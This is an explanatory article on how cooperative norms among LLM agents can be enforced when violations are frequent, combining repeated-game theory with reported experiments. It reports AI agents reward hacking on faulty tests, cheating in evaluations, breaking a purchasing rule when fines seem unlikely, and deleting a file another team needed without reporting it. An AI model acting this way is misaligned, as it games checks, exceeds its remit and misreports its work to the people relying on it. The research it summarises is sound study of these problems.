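# Sustaining cooperative norms among AI agents when violations are common

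## What a norm is, and what changes when violations are common

A cooperative norm is a shared rule under which each member of a group gives up some private gain so that the group does better. Fishing crews that keep to a catch limit follow one, and so do sellers who describe their goods truthfully. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied how groups maintain such norms without a central authority. The basic models assume that members seldom break the rule because the threat of punishment deters them, so the group rarely has to punish anyone.

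That assumption is doubtful for LLM agents, meaning large language models that act on their own over many steps with tools, memory or both. Companies and individuals now use these agents in shared environments, where they write code together, buy supplies and compete for attention. Some agents break rules often, by mistake or for gain. A norm among LLM agents survives only if its enforcement still works when violations are common.

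### Norms, violations and sanctions

A norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a population expect each other to follow and that some of them enforce. A violation is any act that breaks the norm, whatever its cause. A sanction is a penalty that others impose in response, such as a fine, a refusal to cooperate next time, or expulsion.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built all of these into simulations where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots, or fished a shared lake. The norms were plain-language lines in the agents' prompts, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. A separate language model read each agent's recent actions and judged whether they broke a norm. Agents could also report each other, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing from then on.

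A norm includes both a written rule and an expectation about what others do. Visible violations can destroy that expectation even while the rule stays in place. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass, and gave every agent the same instruction not to cheat. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 4% cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

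Some of this effect may have occurred because the record showed agents how to cheat, since a teammate's cheat was working code. Agents copied cheats less often when the record marked them as rejected, but many still copied them. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

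The simplest model of the conflict between private gain and common benefit is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator gets −l, where g is the extra gain from exploiting a partner and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and l are positive, so defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. The model also assumes g − l < 1, so that two cooperators have a higher combined payoff than a defector and a cooperator.

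*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that any prisoner's dilemma can be written in this form. The conversion subtracts the payoff of mutual defection from every entry, then divides by the difference between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The table shows the result for the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave to LLM agents in *CoopEval*, where g and l both equal 1.

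| Row player, column player | General payoffs | With g = 1, l = 1 | Original points in *CoopEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −l, 1 + g | −1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1 + g, −l | 2, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gains g by defecting against a cooperator and avoids a loss of l by defecting against a defector. If l is larger than g, an agent has a stronger reason to violate the norm when it expects others to violate it than when it expects them to comply. Widespread violation then encourages more violation, even apart from any effect of punishment.

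The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and all players share it equally whether they contributed or not. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the factor is 1.5, so a contributed unit returns half a unit to each player. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 units, and if nobody does, each ends with 1. A lone free-rider gets 2 while the two contributors get 1 each. Withdrawing cooperation is a less targeted punishment here than between two players, because it hurts the compliant members along with the violator. Tewolde and colleagues found that LLM agents all defected when they played these dilemmas only once and without enforcement.

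### How repetition sustains cooperation

Repetition changes players' incentives because a partner can respond to a defection in a later round. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that the players will meet for another. At δ = 0.9, an interaction lasts ten rounds on average.

The central result about repeated games is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. According to the theorem, if the interaction is likely enough to continue, players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. "Sustain" means that no player gains by departing from the plan alone. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome. The theorem guarantees only that cooperation is possible, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

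The strategy called grim trigger shows how the result works. A player who follows it cooperates until anyone defects, and from then on defects forever. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps cooperating expects

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 1 + g in this round and 0 in every later one, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

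δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The continuation probability must be at least 0.5 when g = 1 and at least 0.8 when g = 4. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition as r + δ − 1 ≥ 0, on a scale where the payoff is 1 for exploiting a partner and r for mutual cooperation. The two formulas are equivalent when r = 1/(1 + g). The threat is also credible, because once both players have switched to defection, either one would lose l by cooperating alone.

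In this derivation nobody defects, so the punishment never happens and making it harsher has no downside. A designer who trusted the model would choose the harshest punishment available.

### Grim trigger when players make errors

Suppose each player intends to cooperate but defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, and both players see every defection. A round passes without error with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Cooperation therefore has a 0.0975 chance of ending in each round, and ends after 1/0.0975 ≈ 10 rounds on average. If ten players share the norm and a single defection by anyone ends cooperation, a round passes without error with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and cooperation ends after about 2.5 rounds on average. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in this table.

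| Error rate per player | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 rounds | 100 rounds | 10.5 rounds |
| 1% | 50 rounds | 10.5 rounds | 1.6 rounds |
| 5% | 10.3 rounds | 2.5 rounds | 1.0 round |

Payoffs fall just as steeply. With g = l = 1 and δ = 0.99, the interaction lasts 100 rounds on average, and each player expects 100 points in total if there are no errors. With a 5% error rate, a cooperative round yields 0.95 points on average and leads to another cooperative round with probability 0.99 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.8935, so the expected total drops to 0.95/(1 − 0.8935) ≈ 8.9, a loss of more than 90%.

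Players still have an incentive to follow the strategy. A player who deliberately defects in the first round earns 1.9 points on average and nothing afterwards, far less than the 8.9 from following it. The minimum continuation probability rises only from 0.50 to about 0.55. Grim trigger would therefore pass a check of incentives alone, although it now produces very little cooperation. A longer interaction hardly helps, because even an endless one would yield no more than about 9.7 points in total.

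*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which analyzes a version of the game where players take turns, also finds that noise on the partner's side inevitably turns grim trigger into permanent defection. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), deterministic strategies that react only to the partner's last move lose the benefit of repetition as soon as any error occurs, while probabilistic versions lose it gradually as the error rate rises.

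### How often AI agents break rules

An error rate of 5% would be too pessimistic for some current models and much too optimistic for others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan opened its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the results of its safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other end, cheated in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and the four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

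Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, all five models tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

If these cheating rates carried over to a repeated game as error rates, two copies of GPT-6.2 Astra playing grim trigger would cooperate for about 63 rounds. Two copies of Claude Fable 5.2 would cooperate for about 12 rounds, and two copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash for just over one. Nobody has shown that the rates carry over. The tests measured how agents behave on tasks, not how norms work between agents, and a run of a task is a different unit from a round of a game.

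Some of the conduct comes close to breaking a norm among users of a common resource. In one Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent was supposed to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams rely on. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

### Mistakes, opportunists and committed violators

In the arithmetic above, every violation is an accident. Real populations also contain agents that violate norms on purpose, and a sanction that suits one kind of violation can be useless or harmful against the other.

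An honest mistake is either a violation by an agent that meant to comply or a compliant act wrongly recorded as a violation. Clark and colleagues combine both in a single error rate because the record looks the same in either case. A harsher penalty may make an agent more careful, but it cannot deter an act the agent never chose, and it does nothing about a faulty record. The sensible response is to tolerate some violations and restore cooperation quickly, while reducing the errors at their source.

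Opportunists violate a norm when they expect to gain from it, so a penalty deters them if its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for this pattern in twelve language models that acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Gemini 3 Flash complied in 100% of trials when the rule came as a command with no mention of a fine. It complied in 34% when told that a violation carried a $2,400 fine and that an audit was unlikely. When the fine was large and an audit likely, compliance returned to 100%. For an agent that reasons this way, a weak sanction can be worse than none, because the agent then weighs a small expected penalty against a larger gain.

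Committed violators break the norm regardless of incentives. Fines and warnings don't deter them, so the useful responses are to exclude them or limit the harm they can do. They may not intend harm. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some models on bad advice and insecure code that were unrelated to the simulated environments. These models then broke the norms in those environments at much higher rates than models with benign fine-tuning, although they were prompted to comply.

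In one comparison by Okamoto and colleagues, models responded very differently to the same enforcement. When the fine was small, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. The same kind of news changed the compliance of GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, by 11 points, which was not statistically significant. GLM is the closest to a committed violator among the twelve models, but it is an imperfect example because it obeyed a plain command in 83% of trials.

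The three labels describe behaviour in a setting more than they describe fixed types of model. Overall compliance in the basic conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but with the small fine and a neutrally worded rule, compliance fell to 9% or lower in all twelve models when a user mentioned an urgent deadline. An enforcer who classifies an agent only once will misjudge it when the pressures on it change.

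### Three effects of frequent violation

One reason the frequency of violations matters is that enforcers have to carry out the punishments they threaten. In a population of 100 agents that each act once per round, an error rate of 0.1% produces an average of one violation every ten rounds, while a rate of 5% produces five per round. Each sanction leaves someone worse off, and under grim trigger the punisher also loses the 1 point per round that mutual cooperation would have brought. A severe penalty does no damage while it remains a threat, but these losses recur when violations are common, so a milder penalty that restores cooperation may leave everyone better off.

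Frequent violations can also overload the enforcers. If they can handle only two of those five violations, three go unpunished, and opportunists face less risk of punishment.

Frequent mistakes also make a violation weaker evidence about the agent that committed it. Suppose that one agent in ten is a committed violator that breaks the norm in half of all rounds, and that the other nine break it only by mistake. If those nine err in 1% of rounds, an observer who sees a single violation can be 85% sure that it came from a committed violator. If they err in 20% of rounds, the figure drops to 22%. The observer would then have to see the same agent break the norm in four rounds out of four to be about 81% sure.

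This loss of information comes from mistakes by compliant agents. When violations are common because many agents are committed violators, a single violation is still strong evidence that an agent is one of them. In their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt found that penalties based on individual reports could not separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. Enforcement in a noisy population therefore needs a record, which is a stored history of an agent's violations that others can see.

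### What "stable" means

Researchers call an enforcement design stable in three different senses, and a design can meet one while failing another.

In the incentive sense, which underlies the condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g), no agent gains by departing from the design on its own. Clark and colleagues use a stronger version, in which the prescribed action must be strictly better than any other for every record an agent might have. Indifference is not enough, because an agent that loses nothing by skipping its share of the punishing may well skip it.

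Stability as recovery means that compliance returns after a disturbance, such as a burst of errors or an influx of newcomers with bad records. Grim trigger is not stable in this sense, because cooperation between the two players never resumes after a defection. Whether a whole population recovers can depend on small details of the rule. Clark and colleagues simulated two rules that differed only in when agents stopped cooperating with someone, which was after one recorded defection under the stricter rule and after two under the more lenient one. With a 2% error rate in both cases, the population under the stricter rule returned to the same level of cooperation from any starting point. Under the more lenient rule, the population could settle at any of three levels, and it ended at the lowest if it started badly enough.

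A state is stable in the evolutionary sense if rival strategies cannot spread once a few agents adopt them. Universal defection passes both this test and the incentive test, because a lone cooperator among defectors only loses l. Passing either test therefore does not show that a stable state is a good one.

Mistakes can help sustain a cooperative norm. In a population that never makes them, an agent that cooperates unconditionally earns as much as one that would punish defectors, since there are no defectors to punish. Unconditional cooperators can therefore multiply by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. When agents do make mistakes, the two strategies behave differently and earn different payoffs. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) shows that mistakes by cooperators can make conditional cooperation evolutionarily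 stable if the game is likely enough to continue. But these mistakes also trigger retaliation and shorten periods of cooperation.

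## Forgiving a partner's violations in noisy repeated games

When an agent breaks a norm by mistake and its partner retaliates, the damage depends on how long the retaliation lasts. Under grim trigger, the partner never cooperates again. Other strategies end the punishment sooner, but some start new rounds of retaliation and some are easy to exploit. The simplest setting for comparing these strategies is a repeated game between two agents.

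### How one error traps two tit-for-tat players

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered this strategy in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won them. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate indefinitely if neither makes an error. The table shows what happens when player A defects by mistake in round 2, for tit-for-tat and for two strategies discussed below. A's move is listed first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

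| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's error) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

In round 3, B copies A's mistaken defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4, A defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this alternation as a deadlock with no real hope of escape. Only another error can end it, and that error is as likely to produce mutual defection as mutual cooperation.

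To find the long-run result, suppose that each player's intended move flips with probability ε, whether the player meant to cooperate or to defect. Let x be the long-run probability that a player cooperates. A tit-for-tat player cooperates if its partner cooperated last time and no error occurs, or if its partner defected and an error does occur. So

x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x),

and the only solution is x = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. The error rate affects only how fast cooperation decays. In round t, the probability of cooperation is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2, which falls to about 75% after 34 rounds at a 1% error rate and after three rounds at 10%.

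The 50% figure depends on errors turning defection into cooperation as well as the reverse, but an agent that means to break a rule may seldom comply by accident. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, two tit-for-tat players eventually defect at the same time and never cooperate again.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat ends the deadlock by sometimes ignoring a defection. A player using it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. Per Molander in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, worked out how large q can be before a partner gains by defecting:

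q = min(1 − g/(1 + l), 1/(1 + g)).

Each term rules out one way of exploiting the strategy. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains g immediately. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which lowers its payoff from 1 to −l, a loss of 1 + l. The single defection brings no net gain if g ≤ (1 − q)(1 + l), which gives the first term. A partner that always defects earns 1 + g whenever the generous player forgives, or q(1 + g) per round on average. That is no more than the 1 from mutual cooperation if q ≤ 1/(1 + g), which is the second term.

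This derivation assumes the error rate is close to zero and the continuation probability is close to 1. If the continuation probability is lower, retaliation deters less, so q must be lower.

Take g = 1 and l = 0.5, the values that Axelrod and William Hamilton used in their 1981 article on the evolution of cooperation, as Clark and colleagues note. The two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player should forgive one defection in three. With errors in both directions, the long-run probability of cooperation between two such players is

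x = (ε + (1 − 2ε)q) / (1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − q)).

At q = 1/3, this gives about 97% cooperation at a 1% error rate, 79% at 10% and 62% at 25%. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, the figures are 97%, 75% and 50%, so generosity still sustains cooperation where tit-for-tat fails completely.

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) gives a more general result for a broad class of cooperative strategies that respond only to the previous round. If both players use strategies from this class that sometimes cooperate after a defection, they always eventually return to mutual cooperation. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat lack this property.

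### What an exploiter earns

One objection to forgiveness is that it invites exploitation. The table shows the long-run payoff per round that three kinds of partner get against a generous tit-for-tat player, with errors in both directions and g = 1, l = 0.5 and q = 1/3.

| Partner of a generous player | Error rate near 0 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also generous tit-for-tat | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.870 | 0.742 |
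| Always defects | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.769 | 0.813 |
| Alternates defection and cooperation | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.781 |

At low error rates, the objection fails for a partner that always defects. Such a partner earns about a third less than it would by playing the same generous strategy, so an opportunist has no reason to choose permanent defection. The advantage of cooperating disappears at an error rate of about 17%, and at 25% the permanent defector does better.

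Alternating between defection and cooperation is a subtler threat. At q = 1/3 it breaks even when errors are almost absent and pays slightly more than cooperation once they occur, because errors weaken the link between what a partner does and how the generous player responds. With no discounting of the future, the condition for deterring a single defection becomes

(1 − ε)g + εl ≤ (1 − 2ε)(1 − q)[(1 − ε)(1 + l) + ε(1 + g)].

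The highest safe value of q is then 0.325 at a 1% error rate and 0.234 at 10%. At error rates above about 22%, no value is safe, and even tit-for-tat, which never forgives, retaliates too unreliably to deter defection. A designer who expects 10% errors should therefore forgive less than the standard formula recommends. This reduces cooperation modestly, from 79% to 74%.

When errors are very rare, a generous player loses 1/6 of a point per round against a partner that always defects, while a tit-for-tat player loses almost nothing. But forgiveness raises the payoff from every partner that reciprocates. At a 1% error rate, two generous players earn 0.985 points each per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.625 each. If all the conditional cooperators in a population use the same strategy, they do better with the generous one as long as fewer than about 69% of their partners always defect.

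That threshold would be lower if cooperation were worth less. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* also finds that forgiveness fails when the benefits of cooperation are too small or when exploiters already dominate the population.

Another weakness of generous tit-for-tat is that its users have little reason to retaliate. When errors are rare and the partner is generous, a player that never punishes does at least as well as one that does. The strategy therefore fails the strict incentive test that Clark and colleagues apply, and unconditional cooperators can gradually replace the players who make defection unprofitable.

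### Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift

A generous player forgives at random because it can't tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. Contrite tit-for-tat instead makes the player at fault accept one round of punishment. The economist Robert Sugden introduced the idea in the 1980s. Each player has a good or bad standing, and the strategy defects only when the player is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. A player that defects in any other case loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating.

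In the table of moves above, A's mistake in round 2 puts A in bad standing. B justifiably defects in round 3, while A cooperates and so regains good standing. Both then cooperate in round 4. If errors occur only in acting, two contrite players cooperate on a fraction 1/(1 + 2ε) of all moves. They don't need to forgive a permanent defector, who stays in bad standing.

Observation errors defeat this strategy. Suppose A cooperates but B sees a defection. B retaliates, believing that the retaliation is justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it treats B's defection as a new violation and retaliates. When all errors are of this kind, neither player ever believes it is at fault, so both behave exactly like tit-for-tat players and their cooperation falls to 50%. A shared record can prevent this even when it is wrong, if both players accept it as the basis for standing. A would then accept its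 round of punishment for something it didn't do, and cooperation would resume.

A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if its own payoff was good (1 or 1 + g) and switches if it was bad (0 or −l). Equivalently, it cooperates only after rounds in which both players made the same move. If both players use this strategy and A defects by mistake, B gets a bad payoff and switches to defection, while A gets a good one and keeps defecting. Both then get a bad payoff and switch back to cooperation.

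This strategy recovers from isolated errors of either kind. If A wrongly sees a defection, it defects in the next round, both players defect in the round after that, and then both return to cooperating. The strategy does worse when errors are frequent, because a new error often interrupts the recovery. The table gives long-run cooperation for each strategy when both players use it.

| Strategy | Acting errors: 1% | 10% | 25% | Observing errors: 1% | 10% | 25% |
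|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 97% | 79% | 62% | 98% | 86% | 75% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 83% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 76% | 56% | 97% | 76% | 56% |

Win-stay lose-shift has a more serious problem against a partner that always defects. The player switches after every round, so it cooperates half the time, and the defector earns an average of (1 + g)/2 per round. With g = 1, that equals the payoff from mutual cooperation. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) gives a condition for the strategy to be an equilibrium when there are no errors, which is g < δ in the notation used here. This condition fails at g = 1 for any continuation probability δ below 1.

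### When players see only a noisy public signal

In many settings, nobody sees individual moves. Edward Green and Robert Porter analyzed such a case in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces and also when demand is weak. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, a price below a trigger level starts a price war of fixed length, after which the firms resume cooperation. No firm ever cheats, but the price wars still occur, because without them cheating would be profitable.

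The same logic applies to a prisoner's dilemma with a public signal. Suppose the signal is bad with probability α when both players cooperate and with a higher probability β when one defects. After a bad signal both defect for T rounds and then start again. With average payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, the value V of being in the cooperative phase satisfies

V = 1 + δ[(1 − α)V + αδᵀV].

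A player that defects gains g now and raises the chance of punishment by β − α, so defection is unprofitable when

g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δᵀ)V.

With g = 1, δ = 0.99, α = 10% and β = 50%, four rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection. The players cooperate for ten rounds on average, then defect for four as punishment, and earn about 0.72 per round. Permanent punishment would also deter defection, but the players would earn only 0.09 per round.

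Deterring defection with this kind of punishment also requires β to be more than (1 + g) times α, however long the punishment lasts. With g = 1, a defection must more than double the chance of a bad signal. Because each punishment hurts both players, even very patient ones cannot average more than 1 − αg/(β − α) with this design, or 0.75 in the example.

Better outcomes are possible if the signal helps to show who defected. The group can then lower the suspect's payoff while raising its partner's, which wastes much less in total. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin built on this in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) to show that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation in equilibrium if public signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. The error rate doesn't need to approach zero.

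Errors still directly reduce payoffs when the theorem applies. With g = 1, l = 0.5 and 10% acting errors, two players who always try to cooperate earn 0.945 each, so that is the level patient players can approach. The theorem doesn't determine how patient they must be at a given error rate or which equilibrium they will reach. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that no explicit result describes all the equilibrium outcomes of noisy repeated games when the continuation probability is fixed.

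One of their experimental games had g = 2, a continuation probability of 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8. Without errors, grim trigger would sustain cooperation in this game, because it does so at any continuation probability above 2/3, but with these errors permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

### How people played a noisy game

Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each interaction lasted about eight rounds, and then players switched partners. The computer flipped intended moves with a known probability, which was 1/8 in the main treatments and 1/16 or zero in two others. Players learned when their own move had been flipped, but saw only their partner's move after any flip, so they had to guess whether a defection was intentional.

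Noise made people slower to retaliate. In the games with g = 1/3, when a partner defected for the first time after mutual cooperation, players kept cooperating 42% of the time without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16, and 66% at 1/8. With errors, players also returned to cooperation more often after punishing a partner. Overall cooperation was 78% without errors, 82% at an error rate of 1/16, and 59% at 1/8.

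The researchers identified strategies by estimating which mix of 20 candidates best explained the intended moves. The table covers the four games with an error rate of 1/8, and l equals g in all of them. A lenient strategy doesn't retaliate after a single defection. Payoffs are expected points per interaction against the estimated mix of players, and can be compared only within a row.

| g | Cooperation | Share of lenient strategies | Payoff from always defecting | Best payoff among strategies used |
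|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 18% | 3.73 | 3.73 (always defect) |
| 1 | 49% | 62% | 8.53 | 9.03 (grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row) |
| 2/3 | 61% | 60% | 11.33 | 14.72 (two defections after two defections) |
| 1/3 | 59% | 63% | 21.04 | 29.67 (tit-for-two-tats) |

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earned the most at g = 1/3. Always defecting earned 29% less and ordinary grim trigger 19% less. Tit-for-tat came within about 2% of the best payoff, partly because interactions were short and many partners were lenient.

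Nobody appeared to use win-stay lose-shift, even at g = 1/3, where it is an equilibrium with these errors. It would have earned 25.36 points there, less than any of the lenient strategies. The candidate strategies didn't include contrite tit-for-tat, although the players knew about their own errors and so could have used it.

The success of lenient strategies depended on people not trying to exploit them. Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the games, because a partner can alternate between defection and cooperation without triggering punishment. At g = 1/3, a player that defected once at the start and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than the best strategy in use. No detectable share of players used this strategy, but AI agents that can search for strategies over many interactions may be more likely to find it.

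A large minority of players always defected, including 23% at g = 1/3, where doing so paid badly. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never learned what it would earn. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the main result in 2016, the only replication listed in FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies.

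### LLM agents in noisy games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested forgiveness by asking language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). Most cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed tit-for-tat. The researchers turned the strategies into code and ran matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip.

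Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. These payoffs correspond to g = 1 and l = 0.5, so the results can be compared with the strategies analyzed above. The table gives average points per round with a 10% error rate.

| Pair of players | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat (calculated) | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 (calculated) | 2.74 |
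| Cooperative ChatGPT-4o strategies, everyday scenario | 2.74 |
| Cooperative ChatGPT-4o strategies, game-theory prompt | 2.62 |
| Cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies, everyday scenario | 2.51 |
| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 2.25 |
| Cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies, game-theory prompt | 2.07 |

By this measure, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies were about as forgiving as they should have been. Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat when the prompt used the language of game theory, although they had earned 2.99 points in games without errors. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which may have prolonged retaliation after an unlucky error. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Claude wrote much more forgiving strategies. An agent's willingness to forgive can depend on how its task is worded as well as on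 the model.

Willis and colleagues also simulated competition between the attitudes in populations of 12 agents. In each step, a copy of one agent, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff, replaced another agent, until all had the same attitude. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, which wrote separate strategies for the noisy games.

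Noise helped the aggressive strategies in all 24 combinations of model and prompt. When simulations started with equal numbers of each attitude, noise raised the average share that ended with only aggressive agents from 13% to 29% in the first study and from 12.5% to 35% in the second. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, chance would produce 33%. A 10% error rate therefore removed most or all of the disadvantage that aggressive strategies had without noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression, because a player can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

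The effect varied between models. With the standard prompt, the aggressive share rose from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 1% to 44% for Qwen3-Max. The two studies converted strategies into code differently, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

Evidence is mixed on how forgiving models are when they choose each move as they play. Tewolde and colleagues cite Fontana and colleagues (2025), who found that earlier models were more forgiving than people. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews experiments and likewise describes LLMs as mostly cooperating unconditionally and playing tit-for-tat, with little response to changes in the probability that the game continues. But *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which both LLMs and people found trust hard to restore after a betrayal.

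The partner's behavior after the violation may explain some of this difference. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents competed for profit, and each could do better if both held back. The experimenters made one agent's opponent suddenly raise its level to 5.625. The agent responded with 5, the level at which neither could gain by changing its choice alone. When the opponent then dropped to 2.5 as a conciliatory gesture, the agent immediately returned to the cooperative level of 3.75. This was a single demonstration, but it matches the sequence in contrite tit-for-tat, where the player at fault makes the first concession.

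Cooperation also depends on how much history an agent sees. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied this from none to the last 80 rounds in four social dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.99, and found that longer recall eroded cooperation. The experiment didn't add random errors, so it doesn't directly measure forgiveness of mistakes. It suggests that designers can make agents more forgiving by limiting how many past rounds they see, although this also makes it harder for agents to recognize a partner that defects persistently.

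## How many recorded violations to tolerate before excluding an agent

Two agents that keep meeting can judge each other from their shared history. In a large population, however, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so its victims cannot retaliate. Deterrence then depends on third parties who learn what the agent did, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes how this works in online marketplaces, where a seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad rating and may lose the business of many others.

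The third parties need a record of each agent's violations and a tolerance threshold, which is the number or rate of recorded violations at which they stop cooperating with the agent. A low threshold excludes agents that made honest mistakes, while a high one lets opportunists violate norms for a long time before anyone stops cooperating with them. In the simplest simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, the threshold was a single report.

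### The GrimK model

Clark and colleagues worked out how well a threshold can sustain cooperation in a large population. In each round, random pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma. An agent survives each round with probability γ, so it stays for 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average. A newcomer with a clean record replaces each agent that leaves.

The record is a count of marks that starts at 0 and never decreases. Defecting always adds a mark. Cooperating adds one with probability ε, because the agent slipped or the record is wrong.

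An agent is in good standing while it has fewer than K marks. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. Once an agent has K marks, nobody cooperates with it again. This strategy is called GrimK, and with K = 1 it is grim trigger applied to a whole population.

When two agents meet, each sees only the other's count of recorded violations. An agent gets the same mark for refusing to cooperate with an excluded agent as for exploiting a cooperative partner. Agents in good standing therefore use up their own allowance of violations by enforcing the norm.

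### Why K can be neither too low nor too high

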